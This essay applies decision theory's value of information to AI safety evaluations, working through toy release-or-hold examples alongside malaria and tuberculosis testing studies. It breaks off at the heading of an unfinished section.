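# How to value a safety test whose result would change the decision only in some cases

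## When does the result of a safety test matter?

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by choosing after learning something instead of before. The concept comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It applies to a blood test before a treatment, a trial well before an oil field, or a weather forecast before an outdoor wedding. It also applies to safety tests of AI models, in which a developer or an outside evaluator gives a model a set of tasks to learn whether it is dangerous in some way, for example whether it would help an amateur make a weapon or break into other people's computers.

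Safety tests take time and money, and nobody can run all of them. However accurate a test is, it is worth nothing to a decision that its result could not change, so tests can't be ranked by accuracy alone. For example, if a developer would release a model whether the result was good or bad, the test has no effect on the release decision.

### Releasing or holding a model

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must either release it or hold it back. The model is in one of two states, safe or unsafe, and the developer doesn't know which. Holding costs 1 unit whatever the state, in delay and lost sales. Releasing a safe model costs nothing, and releasing an unsafe one costs 10. These are toy numbers, but they are enough to show most of what can happen. The payoffs, written as costs, are:

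| | Model is safe | Model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 10 |
| Hold | 1 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe. The expected loss is 10*p* from releasing and 1 from holding, so holding is better once *p* exceeds 10%, the break-even probability. Weather forecasters call the general form the cost-loss rule. A precaution that costs *C* and averts a loss of *L* is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds *C*/*L*. Averaging losses assumes that the units already reflect how bad each outcome is for the person deciding, so that a loss of 10 is ten times as bad as a loss of 1. A developer who is especially averse to disasters should include that aversion when setting the loss from releasing an unsafe model, which is 10 here.

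The break-even probability depends only on the costs, so no conventional figure can replace it. If the cost of releasing an unsafe model rises from 10 to 100, the break-even probability falls from 10% to 1%. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) complained that most statisticians claimed to consider consequences but based their decisions on the figures 5% and 95%, out of something like superstition.

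Before any test, the developer estimates a 5% probability that the model is unsafe (the prior), perhaps from experience with earlier models. Since this is below the 10% threshold, releasing the model is the best choice without a test and is therefore the default action.

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.8, meaning that it flags 80% of unsafe models, and a specificity of 0.9, meaning that it clears 90% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be unsafe, and the test would flag 40 of them. The other 950 would be safe, and the test would flag 95 of those by mistake. So 40 of the 135 flagged models would be unsafe, and a flag raises the probability that a model is unsafe from 5% to about 30%. Of the 865 cleared models, 10 would be unsafe, so a clear result lowers the probability to about 1.2%.

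If the test flags the model, the developer should hold the release. A flagged model is still more likely to be safe than not, but its 30% chance of being unsafe is above the break-even point. If the test doesn't flag the model, the developer should release it as already planned, so only a flag changes the decision.

### The sure-thing principle

A result matters to a decision only if it would change the action. The logical basis for this rule is a principle that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in the 1950s. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, introduces it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property. The businessman considers the next presidential election relevant to how attractive the purchase is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was. So he should buy now, without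 knowing who will win.

Savage called this the sure-thing principle. More generally, suppose a person would not prefer action *f* to action *g*, whether he knew that some event had happened or knew that it had not. Then he does not prefer *f* to *g* when he does not know which is true. If he would also prefer *g* to *f* in one of the two cases, and does not regard that case as virtually impossible, then he prefers *g* overall. The same reasoning applies to any finite list of events of which exactly one must happen, such as the possible results of a test.

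The same reasoning applies to a safety test, with the test result in place of the election. If releasing a model is best whether or not the test flags it, then releasing it is best now. A developer who waits for the result takes the same action in every state as one who doesn't, and gets the same payoff minus the cost of the test. The election affected how well the businessman's purchase would turn out, but not whether he should buy. In the same way, a test result can be very bad news about a model without changing what the developer should do.

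The principle holds only if the action does not change the probability of the event, a condition that Savage's story leaves implicit and that Richard Jeffrey and later Judea Pearl pointed out. If buying the property would help one candidate win, the businessman can't reason as he did. A test that finishes before the release decision usually meets the condition, though a firm that has already settled on release might look less hard for problems as a result.

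The economist Maurice Allais also raised a famous objection to the sure-thing principle, and Savage admits that his first reaction agreed with it. Given a choice between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain money. Given a choice between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, many of the same people go for the larger prize. Together these choices violate the principle. Savage showed why by turning the gambles into a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first pair of gambles, tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 whichever option a person picks, and in the second pair they pay nothing. Only tickets 1 to 11 can make a difference, and on those tickets both pairs offer the same choice between $500,000 on all eleven and $2,500,000 on ten of them with nothing on the other.

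After seeing this, Savage reversed one of his preferences and said that he had corrected an error. Many people don't reverse theirs, so the principle is doubtful as a description of how people behave. Savage wanted it mainly as a standard for checking his own decisions. His argument that a choice should not depend on cases where it makes no difference seems strong for that purpose.

### A test can be informative and still irrelevant

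Savage also distinguishes two ways an observation can fail to matter. He calls it irrelevant to a decision when the same action remains best after every result. He calls it utterly irrelevant when each result has the same probability in every state, so no result changes the probabilities of the states. For example, a coin toss is utterly irrelevant to whether a model is safe.

A test can be informative and still be irrelevant to a decision. Suppose the developer in the running example has a prior of 1% instead of 5%. Of 1,000 models, 10 are unsafe, and the test flags 8 of them along with 99 safe ones, so a flag raises the probability of danger to about 7.5%. Although that is more than seven times the prior, the developer should still release, because it is below the 10% threshold. Savage observes that people will agree about which observations are utterly irrelevant, whatever their priors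 and available actions. They can disagree about plain irrelevance, so two people who agree on a test's accuracy can still disagree about whether it is worth running.

Whether a test result matters depends as much on the list of actions as on the prior. Suppose the developer with the 1% prior can also release the model with extra monitoring, which costs 0.3 units and halves the loss if the model turns out to be unsafe. This option is better than a plain release when the probability that the model is unsafe exceeds 6%. A flag raises that probability to 7.5%, so it now changes the action. It is therefore worth checking whether the list of actions is too short before declaring a test useless. No formula will supply a missing option, and Raiffa and Schlaifer assume that the decision-maker has already used judgement to list the reasonable contenders.

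Some medical tests aren't worth running because no result would change the treatment. In *Value of Information*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Vaniver describes finding a tick on his arm and looking into a test for Lyme disease. The advice was not to test anyone who had no symptoms after 30 days. This surprised him until he considered false positives. Without symptoms, "no treatment" might be the better choice even after a positive result, in which case the test couldn't change the decision. A reader of the essay reports secondhand that a hospital follows the rule "don't test if it won't change the treatment", and that its staff skipped a simple cancer test on an elderly woman with classic symptoms because she needed treatment for something else first.

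Even when the stakes are high, a test can be worth little if its result is unlikely to change the decision. Vaniver recounts a study in which Kleinmuntz and Willis estimated, for the US Department of Homeland Security, the value of detailed terrorism assessments of critical infrastructure sites in California. Experts had already given rough estimates for each site. For some sites, those estimates made it obvious whether the department should invest in reducing the risk, so a detailed assessment would only have confirmed the plan. The largest loss at stake at any site was $6 billion, but the expected value of a detailed assessment was at most $1.1 million per site.

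### Tests that matter only in part

Most real tests fall somewhere between deciding everything and deciding nothing, and they can do so in three ways that call for different treatment.

Sometimes only some of a test's possible results would change the decision. In the running example, a flag stops the release and a clear result lets it go ahead as planned. Savage gives an example with five possible results. A shopper can buy up to three pounds of grapes of uncertain quality, and without further information the best choice is one pound. The shopper can taste a few grapes or ask another customer, and the results range from discouraging to very encouraging. The best purchases after each result, in that order, are zero, one, one, two and three pounds. Two of the five results therefore leave the purchase unchanged, and on Savage's numbers their combined probability is 46%.

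What a test measures may also affect the payoffs only in some circumstances. Suppose that a test measures whether a model can write working malware, and that the developer has put filters around the model to block such requests. The capability does harm only if the filters fail. The test is then relevant to only part of what could go wrong, a property called partial relevance, and the developer usually has to decide without knowing which part will matter.

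A test may also be run only if something else triggers it. Vaniver's blood test was pointless for a person without symptoms but would have been worth having for someone with a rash and a fever, so the sensible plan was to wait and see whether symptoms appeared. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe the general pattern as a sequence of sub-experiments, in which the experimenter asks whether to perform a second one if the first has a particular outcome. Anyone who values such a test in advance has to allow for the chance that it never takes place.

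People use the word "trigger" for two different things, which causes some confusion. A developer may announce that it will hold back any model that scores above 60% on a test of hacking skill. Here the test has already been run, and its score triggers an action. A developer may instead announce that it will run the hacking test whenever a model uses much more computing power than the last one did, or whenever a user reports a break-in. Here an event triggers the test, and until that event occurs there is no result to act on. The score threshold determines which results change the decision, and the triggering event determines how often there are any results. A single score can serve both purposes, as when a high score on a cheap screening test triggers an expensive investigation.

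### Where the theory comes from

Savage's book, first published in 1954, gave the subject its foundations, including personal probabilities, utilities, and the argument that a free observation can't lower the expected value of a decision, since the person can ignore it. A year earlier, the mathematician David Blackwell had studied when one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever the decision. This is true exactly when the worse experiment is equivalent to the better one with noise added. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, shows that when there are only two states, the comparison comes down to the two kinds of error, which for a safety test are missed dangers and false alarms. Many pairs of tests can't be ranked this way because one misses fewer dangers and the other raises fewer false alarms, so which is better can depend on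 who is deciding and what is at stake.

Raiffa and Schlaifer, at Harvard Business School, took Savage's principles as given and tried to make them usable. A decision problem in their scheme has six parts: the available actions, the possible states, the experiments one could run, the outcomes those experiments could have, a utility for every combination of these, and probabilities for the states and outcomes. They distinguished terminal analysis, which is choosing an action once a result is in, from preposterior analysis, which is choosing which experiment to run, if any. Preposterior analysis requires working out beforehand what one would do after each possible result. In his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, Ronald Howard asked how much a decision-maker should pay to learn an uncertain fact before acting.

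### Other things a test is good for

All of this concerns a test's value to one decision. People run tests for other reasons too, so a test that can't change this week's release may still be valuable.

Research is one such reason. The statistician Lindley proposed a measure for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. It builds on Shannon's theory of information and depends on the experimenter's prior, but it doesn't require payoffs. A test can therefore do well on Lindley's measure and still be irrelevant in Savage's sense, as with the developer whose estimate of danger rose from 1% to 7.5% and who released anyway. A laboratory studying how dangerous capabilities develop might gladly pay for such a test.

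A result that can't change this release may still change how the developer trains the next model, or which safeguards it builds over the following year. Those are separate decisions with their own actions, priors and payoffs, and the same rule applies to each.

Reassurance and public trust are harder to value. Vaniver separates "peace of mind" from the value of information and doubts that a test always provides it, because with a 2% false positive rate, the distress of the few people with false alarms might outweigh everyone else's relief. Public trust in a developer has the same weakness, since a false alarm can deprive the developer of trust that a clean result would have earned. Trust also depends on how customers, regulators and journalists respond to a published result, which a table of the losses from releasing and holding leaves out. A developer who defends a test on these grounds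 needs a separate estimate of whose trust it would win and what those people would do differently.

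## How is the value of a test calculated before its result is known?

A developer can use preposterior analysis to value a test before paying for it. In simple cases, this takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### Working backwards from the results

Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a two-stage procedure. For each possible result, the analyst first finds the action with the highest expected utility given that result. The analyst then averages the expected utilities of those actions, weighting each by the probability of its result.

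In the running example, releasing an unsafe model costs 10, holding costs 1, and the prior is 5%. The test flags 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The first stage gives this table:

| Result | Probability of the result | Probability of danger after it | Expected loss from releasing | Loss from holding | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.135 | 0.296 | 2.96 | 1 | Hold |
| Clear | 0.865 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 1 | Release |

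The second stage averages the losses from the best actions. The developer loses 1 with probability 0.135 and about 0.12 with probability 0.865, an average of 0.235. Without the test, it would release and expect to lose 0.5. The test is therefore worth the difference, 0.265, which is the most the developer should pay for it. Decision analysts call this the expected value of sample information.

Another way to reach the same answer is to compare complete plans. With two results and two actions, there are four plans. The expected loss is 0.5 for releasing regardless of the result, 1 for holding regardless of the result, 0.235 for holding after a flag and releasing after a clear result, and 1.265 for doing the reverse. Raiffa and Schlaifer prove that the two methods always lead to the same course of action, but they prefer to work result by result, partly because it is often easier. For example,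 Savage's grape shopper has four possible purchases and five possible results, which makes 1,024 plans to compare, while working result by result requires calculating only 20 expected utilities.

### Why only decision-changing results count

The value of a test can also be written as a sum over its results, which shows where the value comes from. Call the default action *d*, and call the best action after result *r* *b*(*r*). Let U(*a* | *r*) be the expected utility of action *a* given result *r*, and P(*r*) the probability of that result. A developer who chooses after seeing the result can expect

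Σ P(*r*) × U(*b*(*r*) | *r*)

where Σ means adding up over all possible results. A developer who takes the default action without looking can expect

Σ P(*r*) × U(*d* | *r*)

The second sum is just the expected utility of acting now, because averaging over results that one ignores gives back the original expectation. Subtracting it from the first gives the value of the test:

Value = Σ P(*r*) × [U(*b*(*r*) | *r*) − U(*d* | *r*)]

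If the best action after a result is the default action, the bracket is zero because it subtracts the action's value from itself. So only results that change the decision add value, and each adds its probability times the gain from switching. In the running example, the only such result is a flag, which has a probability of 0.135. Holding after a flag gains 2.96 − 1 = 1.96, so the test is worth 0.135 × 1.96 = 0.265.

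A clear result adds nothing to the test's value, even though it is good news. It lowers the probability of danger from 5% to 1.2% and the expected loss from releasing from 0.5 to 0.12. But a flag raises that expected loss to 2.96, and the two changes cancel out on average. A developer who would release either way therefore still expects to lose 0.5 before seeing the result.

Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the test leads the developer to hold 40 unsafe ones, saving 9 units on each, or 360 in all. It also leads the developer to hold 95 safe ones, wasting 1 unit on each. The net gain is 360 − 95 = 265 units, or 0.265 per model.

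### Perfect information as a ceiling

A perfect test would flag all 50 unsafe models and no safe ones. The developer would save 9 units on each of the 50, which is 450 units per 1,000 models, or 0.45 per model. This is the value of perfect information. No test of whether the model is safe can be worth more to this decision, so the developer can reject any test that costs more than 0.45 units per model, however accurate it is. This limit is easy to calculate because it depends only on the prior and the payoffs.

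The actual test falls short of the ceiling by 0.185. For every 1,000 models, it loses 90 units by missing 10 unsafe ones and another 95 units through 95 false alarms. Each false alarm loses only a ninth as much as a missed unsafe model, but safe models are so much more common that false alarms account for slightly more of the total loss.

### Why the value cannot be negative

Each bracket in the formula compares the best action after a result with another action available at the time. The difference can't be negative, so the value of a free test can't be negative either.

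The statistician I. J. Good published a well-known proof of this in 1967. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse. One probability that the horse will win takes into account only that the champion jockey is riding it, while another takes into account many other facts as well. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, each is correct relative to its own evidence, so he asked why anyone should prefer to base a bet on the second. Good answered that a person who uses the extra evidence can expect to do at least as well, and can expect to do better if it might change the bet. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

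Good's proof depends on the order of averaging and choosing. Someone who acts now averages each action's value over all the possible test results, then picks the action with the highest average. Someone who waits for the result picks the best action for each possible result, then averages the values of those choices. The person who waits can always pick the action they would have taken without the test, whatever the result, so their average is never lower.

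Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, explains the theorem with a graph, and he found that Ramsey had drawn one like it. For the running example, the graph shows the expected loss from the best action against the probability of danger. The loss rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the probability goes from 0 to 10%, then stays at 1 because the developer holds. The test replaces the prior of 5% with either 1.2% or 29.6%, which average 5% when weighted by how likely each is. The expected loss with the test is the height, at 5%, of a straight line joining the points on the graph at 1.2% and 29.6%. The line is at 0.235 there and the graph is at 0.5, and the difference is the value of the test. If both points were on the same straight stretch of the graph, the line would run along it and the test would have no value.

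The theorem applies to one person who maximises expected utility and reads the result correctly. It also assumes that running the test doesn't change the state or the available actions. Striking a match to see whether it is dry would break this assumption. The result doesn't have to be a clear pass or fail. Skyrms describes an extension by Paul Graves to observations that only make something more or less probable, which would cover an expert's impression after an afternoon with a model.

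Blackwell's comparison of experiments shows that the value of a real test lies between zero and the value of perfect information, whatever the decision. Any real test of the state is equivalent to a perfect test with noise added, and having no test is equivalent to having one whose results are pure noise.

### How the value depends on the prior

The same test can be worth a lot to one developer and nothing to another. In the table below, the payoffs and the test stay the same and only the prior changes.

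| Prior | Default action | Decision-changing result | Probability of that result | Gain from switching | Value of the test | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | None | – | – | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5% | Release | Flag | 0.135 | 1.96 | 0.265 | 0.45 |
| 10% | Either | Flag, if the default is to release | 0.17 | 3.71 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 20% | Hold | Clear | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
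| 40% | Hold | None | – | – | 0 | 0.60 |

The test is worth most at the break-even probability, where the developer has no reason to favour either action. Below it, the developer plans to release, so only a flag can change the decision. Above it, the developer plans to hold, so only a clear result can. At a prior of 1%, a flag is too weak to stop the release, and at 40%, a clear result is too weak to allow it. Perfect information still has some value at both priors, so a more accurate test might be worth running there.

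How often a test changes the decision is a poor guide to its value. With a prior of 30%, the test clears the model 69% of the time, and each clear result changes the decision from holding to releasing. But a cleared model has an 8.7% chance of being unsafe, just below the break-even point, so releasing it gains only 0.13. The test is then worth 0.09. With a prior of 5%, it changes the decision 13.5% of the time but is worth almost three times as much. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, make a similar criticism of the usual methods for testing how sensitive a medical decision is to its assumptions. Because those methods measure only how likely the decision is to change, Felli and Hazen proposed using the value of perfect information instead.

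### The testing range

The test starts to have value at a prior somewhere between 1% and 5%, and stops having value at a prior somewhere between 20% and 40%. The priors between those two points make up the testing range. Pauker and Kassirer derived formulas for both ends in a medical journal article, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They consider a doctor who can withhold treatment, test, or treat without testing. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below what they call the testing threshold, treat without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold, and test if it is between the two.

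Holding a model back corresponds to treating a patient, since both are precautions. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, works through the algebra with three costs. *B* is the cost of failing to treat someone who has the disease, *C* is the cost of treating someone who doesn't, and *T* is the cost of the test. In the running example, *C* is 1. *B* is 9, because releasing an unsafe model costs 10 and holding it back still costs 1. The break-even probability is *C*/(*C* + *B*), which is 10% as before.

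If *p* is the prior, the three options have these expected costs:

- No precaution: *p* × *B*
- Precaution without a test: (1 − *p*) × *C*
- Test, then act on the result: *p* × (1 − sensitivity) × *B* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × *C* + *T*

At the lower end of the range, testing costs the same as taking no precaution. Setting those two expressions equal and solving for *p* gives

Lower end = [(1 − specificity) × *C* + *T*] / [sensitivity × *B* + (1 − specificity) × *C*]

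At the upper end, testing costs the same as taking the precaution straight away, which gives

Upper end = [specificity × *C* − *T*] / [(1 − sensitivity) × *B* + specificity × *C*]

If the test is free, the lower end in the running example is 0.1/7.3, or about 1.4%, and the upper end is 0.9/2.7, or about 33%.

When the test has a cost, the range of priors at which it is worth running narrows from both ends. If the test costs 0.1, the range is 2.7% to 30%. If it costs 0.3, the range is 5.5% to 22%, so the developer with the 5% prior should release without testing. This agrees with the earlier finding that this developer should pay at most 0.265. At a cost of 0.63, the two ends meet at the break-even probability, and at any higher cost the test isn't worth running whatever the prior.

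Likelihood ratios provide a shortcut for a free test. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. The ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8, for a flag and 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for a clear result. Multiplying the prior odds of danger by the ratio gives the odds after the result. The break-even odds are 1 to 9. A flag can raise the odds to that level only if they start at 1 to 72 (a probability of 1.4%) or higher. A clear result can lower them to that level only if they start at 1 to 2 (a probability of 33%) or lower.

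In odds, the upper end of the range is 36 times the lower end. This ratio equals the likelihood ratio of a flag divided by that of a clear result, and Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) point out in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* that it depends only on the test's accuracy. So when the test is free, changing the payoffs moves the range but doesn't change the ratio between its ends.

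Higher stakes can therefore make a test worthless. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 100 instead of 10. The testing range moves down to between 0.13% and 4.3%, which leaves a prior of 5% above it. A clear result would leave a 1.2% chance of danger, but the break-even probability is now 1%, so the developer should hold the model back whatever the result. The developer would need a more accurate test for any result to justify a release.

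### Malaria tests in Burkina Faso

Health workers in rural Burkina Faso used to treat fevers as malaria without testing. After rapid tests became available, World Health Organization guidelines recommended testing every feverish patient and treating only those who tested positive. Bisoffi and colleagues checked whether that advice made sense for four groups of patients, using data on 5,220 people from earlier studies.

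The calculation first counted only deaths. It assumed that the standard drug kills 1 patient in 10,000, and that untreated malaria kills 3.7% of children under five and 0.14% of older patients (called "adults"). The break-even probability is roughly the drug's risk of death divided by that of untreated malaria, or 0.3% for children and 7.1% for adults. The calculation then combined these figures with the test's accuracy in each season. To include money, it used a test price of €0.71, a drug price of €1 for a child and €2 for an adult, and a value of €3,150 for each death averted.

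| Patient with fever | Probability of malaria | Testing range, ignoring money | Best choice, ignoring money | Testing range, counting money | Best choice, counting money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, dry season | 3.2% | 0.08–3.1% | Treat without testing | 1.0–2.8% | Treat without testing |
| Child, rainy season | 63.1% | 0.2–3.2% | Treat without testing | None | Treat without testing |
| Adult, dry season | 1.7% | 1.8–89.9% | Neither | 50.6–54.7% | Neither |
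| Adult, rainy season | 25.1% | 3–60.9% | Test | None | Neither, or treat with a cheaper drug |

If prices are ignored, only adults in the rainy season fall inside the testing range. Malaria is so dangerous for young children, and the drug so safe, that a nurse should treat a feverish child even after a negative test. Once prices are included, the nurse should test nobody. In two of the groups, no testing range remains because the test costs more than it could be worth at any prior. For an adult in the rainy season, the test could be worth at most €0.64, slightly less than its price.

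The cheaper drug combination costs €0.14 for an adult and appeared to work as well in the area. Adding this option lowers the adult break-even probability from 52.5% to 10.3%, so the nurse's best choice for an adult in the rainy season becomes treatment without a test.

If money is ignored, the conclusions for the dry season are close calls. Adults fall below the testing range by 0.1 percentage points, and children are above it by the same margin. The researchers think their figure for deaths from treatment is probably too high. Halving it would roughly halve the lower end of the range for dry-season adults, to about 0.9%, which would make testing them the best choice. The case against testing these adults is much stronger when money is counted, because their 1.7% chance of malaria is far below 50.6%. But that depends on the value given to a death averted. The researchers also tried €525,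 and at that value the standard drug isn't worth its price for an adult even when malaria is certain, so no test result could justify using it.

### Tuberculosis tests in Uganda

In Uganda, doctors had a molecular test for tuberculosis called Xpert, but often didn't use it. A study by Hermans and colleagues followed HIV-positive patients who had symptoms of the disease but whose sputum looked clear under a microscope. Of the 90 who started treatment, 18 had tested positive, 22 had tested negative and 50 hadn't taken the test. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2017) uses the threshold approach to examine whether skipping the test could be reasonable.

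In patients like these, Xpert has a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 99%. Of the 171 people tested, 19 had a positive result. From this, Decroo and colleagues estimated that about 29 had tuberculosis, so the prior was 17%. Nobody had worked out a break-even probability for Uganda, so they used one of 12% from a study in Rwanda. The prior is higher than that, so the default is to treat. They calculated the upper end of the testing range as 28%, using rounded steps on a logarithmic scale. An exact calculation gives about 26%. Either way, a patient with the average prior is inside the range and should take the test.

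A positive Xpert result is very strong evidence (likelihood ratio 61) and raises the probability of disease from 17% to about 93%. But it doesn't change the decision, because the doctor would have treated the patient anyway. A negative result is much weaker evidence, but it lowers the probability to about 7.5%, below the 12% threshold for treatment. The test's whole value for this patient therefore comes from the negative result.

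Doctors who treated patients without testing them, or after a negative result, may still have been right. Swollen lymph nodes have a likelihood ratio of about 3.2, so they would raise a patient's probability of tuberculosis from 17% to about 40%, well above the testing range. Half of the untested patients had signs of tuberculosis outside the lungs, compared with 17% of those tested. This fits with doctors skipping the test when they were already confident enough to treat, but doesn't prove it, because nobody recorded the doctors' estimates for each patient.

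The borrowed figure of 12% is a bigger problem. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews the few studies that estimate when to treat tuberculosis. The Rwandan figure, 11.9% before rounding, includes cost and the regret doctors would feel over a wrong decision, and without those it is 2.8%. When researchers asked health professionals at what probability they would treat, the answers were 52.5% in Rwanda and 25% in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh.

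For the same patients and the same test, the break-even probability determines which result, if any, gives the test its value. At 2.8%, doctors should treat the average Ugandan patient even after a negative result, so the test is worth nothing. At 12%, its value comes from negative results. At 25%, the default is not to treat, and the value comes from positive results.

One explanation de Rooij and colleagues give for the gap is that doctors see a death from unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. If a doctor still holds that view after thinking it over, the payoffs should include it, and the higher threshold is right for that doctor. If the view only reflects a reluctance to act, the lower threshold is better. More data on Xpert's accuracy wouldn't settle which is the case.

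### Accuracy and changes in belief

People often talk as if the value of a test were the same thing as its accuracy. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) begin a primer on medical decisions by locating a test's value in its sensitivity and specificity, though they go on to bring in costs when choosing where to set the cutoff for a positive result. Sensitivity and specificity do matter, but how much each one matters depends on the prior and the payoffs. For the developer with the 5% prior, the value of any test for which a flag would stop the release is

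Value = 0.45 × sensitivity − 0.95 × (1 − specificity)

The first number, 0.45, is the 5% chance that the model is unsafe times the 9 units saved by holding it. The second, 0.95, is the 95% chance that the model is safe times the 1 unit wasted by holding it. For this developer, losing a percentage point of specificity therefore lowers the test's value about twice as much as gaining a point of sensitivity raises it. A test that catches 95% of unsafe models but flags 40% of safe ones is worth 0.05 units, while one that catches half of the unsafe models and flags 1% of safe ones is worth 0.22.

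The share of correct results is an even less useful guide. Someone who declares every model safe without looking at it will be right 95% of the time, but the declaration is worth nothing. The test in the running example is right only 89.5% of the time but is worth 0.265.

Measured accuracy can also be unreliable. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter from a book on assessing medical technology, lists 13 studies that estimated the sensitivity of CT scans for detecting the spread of lung cancer to lymph nodes in the chest. The estimates ranged from 29% to 95%. If the sensitivity in the running example were equally uncertain, with specificity fixed at 90%, the value of the test could be from 0.04 to 0.33. The chapter also warns that sensitivity can differ between groups of patients, since a test may miss more cases when the disease is at an early stage. Similarly, a sensitivity measured on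 obviously dangerous models may overstate how well the test would detect a model that is dangerous only in subtle ways.

A test can be expected to change the developer's estimate a lot and still have no value, because the decision may stay the same. Suppose the developer's prior probability of danger is 60%. A flag would raise it to 92% and a clear result would lower it to 25%, so the test moves the estimate by 34 percentage points on average. But all these probabilities are above 10%, so the developer should hold whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives a similar example from medicine. Patients with typical angina, a pattern of chest pain, have a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An exercise test would raise that to 98% or lower it to 76%, and most doctors would start treatment at either figure.

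Suppose the prior is 9%, and the only available test flags 40% of unsafe models and 30% of safe ones. A flag raises the probability of danger to 11.7%, and a clear result lowers it to 7.8%. The average movement is less than 2 percentage points, and this test would score far lower on Lindley's measure of information than the one in the previous example. But a flag moves the probability past the break-even point, so the test is worth 0.05, and a developer who could run it for 0.02 should do so.

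## What is a test worth if it bears on only part of the decision?

In the earlier example of a model with filters around it, the ability to write malware does harm only if the filters fail. A natural way to value a test for this ability is to estimate what the test would be worth if the filters failed, then multiply that by the probability that they fail.

That is correct if the developer will find out whether the filters work before deciding on the release. If the developer has to decide without knowing, the product can be too high or too low.

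### Two ways for the product to be wrong

To see both errors, suppose that the filters have a 50% chance of working, that the model has a 50% chance of having the ability, and that the two are independent. The test detects the ability without error. The payoffs below are gains, and holding the model always yields 0.

| Payoff from releasing | Filters work | Filters fail, model can't write malware | Filters fail, model can write malware |
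|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate stakes | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| High stakes | 10 | −1 | −100 |

Suppose the stakes are moderate and the developer learns first whether the filters work. If they work, the developer releases the model whatever the test result. If they fail, releasing without the test has an expected payoff of 0, which is no better than holding. With the test, the developer can release only a model that lacks the ability, which gains 5 half the time, or 2.5 on average. Since the filters fail in half of all cases, the test is worth 1.25 on average.

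If the developer doesn't know about the filters, releasing after a clean result yields 5 or 10 with equal probability, an average of 7.5. Releasing after a bad result yields −5 or 10, an average of 2.5. Both are better than holding, so the developer releases either way and the test is worth 0, less than the product of 1.25.

With high stakes, the error goes the other way. A developer who knows that the filters have failed should hold the model whatever the test shows, because even the better outcome of releasing it is a loss of 1. A developer who knows that the filters work should release it whatever the test shows. The test is worth 0 in both cases, so the product is 0.

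Without a test, a developer who doesn't know whether the filters work would hold the model, because releasing it has an expected payoff of −20.25. A bad result lowers that payoff to −45, but a clean result raises it to 4.5, so the developer should then release. A clean result comes up half the time, so the test is worth half of 4.5, or 2.25. If the filters had definitely failed, the decision would be the same whether the loss was 1 or 100, but the size of the loss matters a great deal when the developer is unsure whether they work.

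### How the other circumstance moves the threshold

Let *q* be the probability that the filters fail. Let *g* be the gain from releasing instead of holding if they fail, which depends on the test result, and let *h* be the gain if they work. Without knowing about the filters, the developer should release after a given result if

*q* × *g* + (1 − *q*) × *h* > 0

or, rearranged, if *g* is greater than −(1 − *q*) × *h*/*q*. In the example this threshold is −10, because the prospect of gaining 10 if the filters work justifies risking a loss of up to 10 if they fail. For a developer who knows that they have failed, the threshold is 0. Payoffs of 5 and −5 fall on opposite sides of 0 but on the same side of −10. Payoffs of −1 and −100 do the reverse.

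The two thresholds are the same when *h* is 0, meaning that releasing and holding are equally good if the filters work. Multiplying by *q* then gives the right answer even if the developer never learns whether the filters work. But a developer usually has something to gain from releasing a model whose filters work, so *h* is unlikely to be 0.

The test's value also does not always rise with the probability that it is relevant. With the high stakes, the test is worth 2.25 when the filters have a 50% chance of failing and 3.9 when they have a 20% chance. It is worth more at 20% because a release after a clean result is more likely to turn out well. At 5% it is worth nothing, since the developer should release even after a bad result. With the moderate stakes, the test has no value until the probability of failure exceeds two thirds.

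Often the developer will have only partial information about the circumstance. Suppose a quick check of the filters gives the right answer 80% of the time. With the moderate stakes, if the check suggests the filters have failed, a bad test result now makes holding better than releasing, so the malware test is worth 1. If the check suggests they work, the test is worth 0. The test's value before the check is therefore 0.5, between the 0 for a developer who knows nothing about the filters and the 1.25 for one who knows for certain whether they work.

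The test's worth depends on what the developer will know at the last moment when it can still act. A company that serves a model from its own computers might be able to withdraw it as soon as the filters break. If little harm happens before then, the company can value the test as if it will know whether the filters break before it has to decide. A company that publishes the model for anyone to download can't assume this, because it can't withdraw the model later.

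Medicine has the same difficulty with treatments that suit only some patients. Rothery, Alarid Escudero and colleagues (2025) point out in *PD144 Uncertainty In Precision Medicine* that separate decisions for separate groups are possible only when doctors can identify the characteristics that define the groups. If identifying them takes another test, somebody has to value that test too.

### Learning one input out of several

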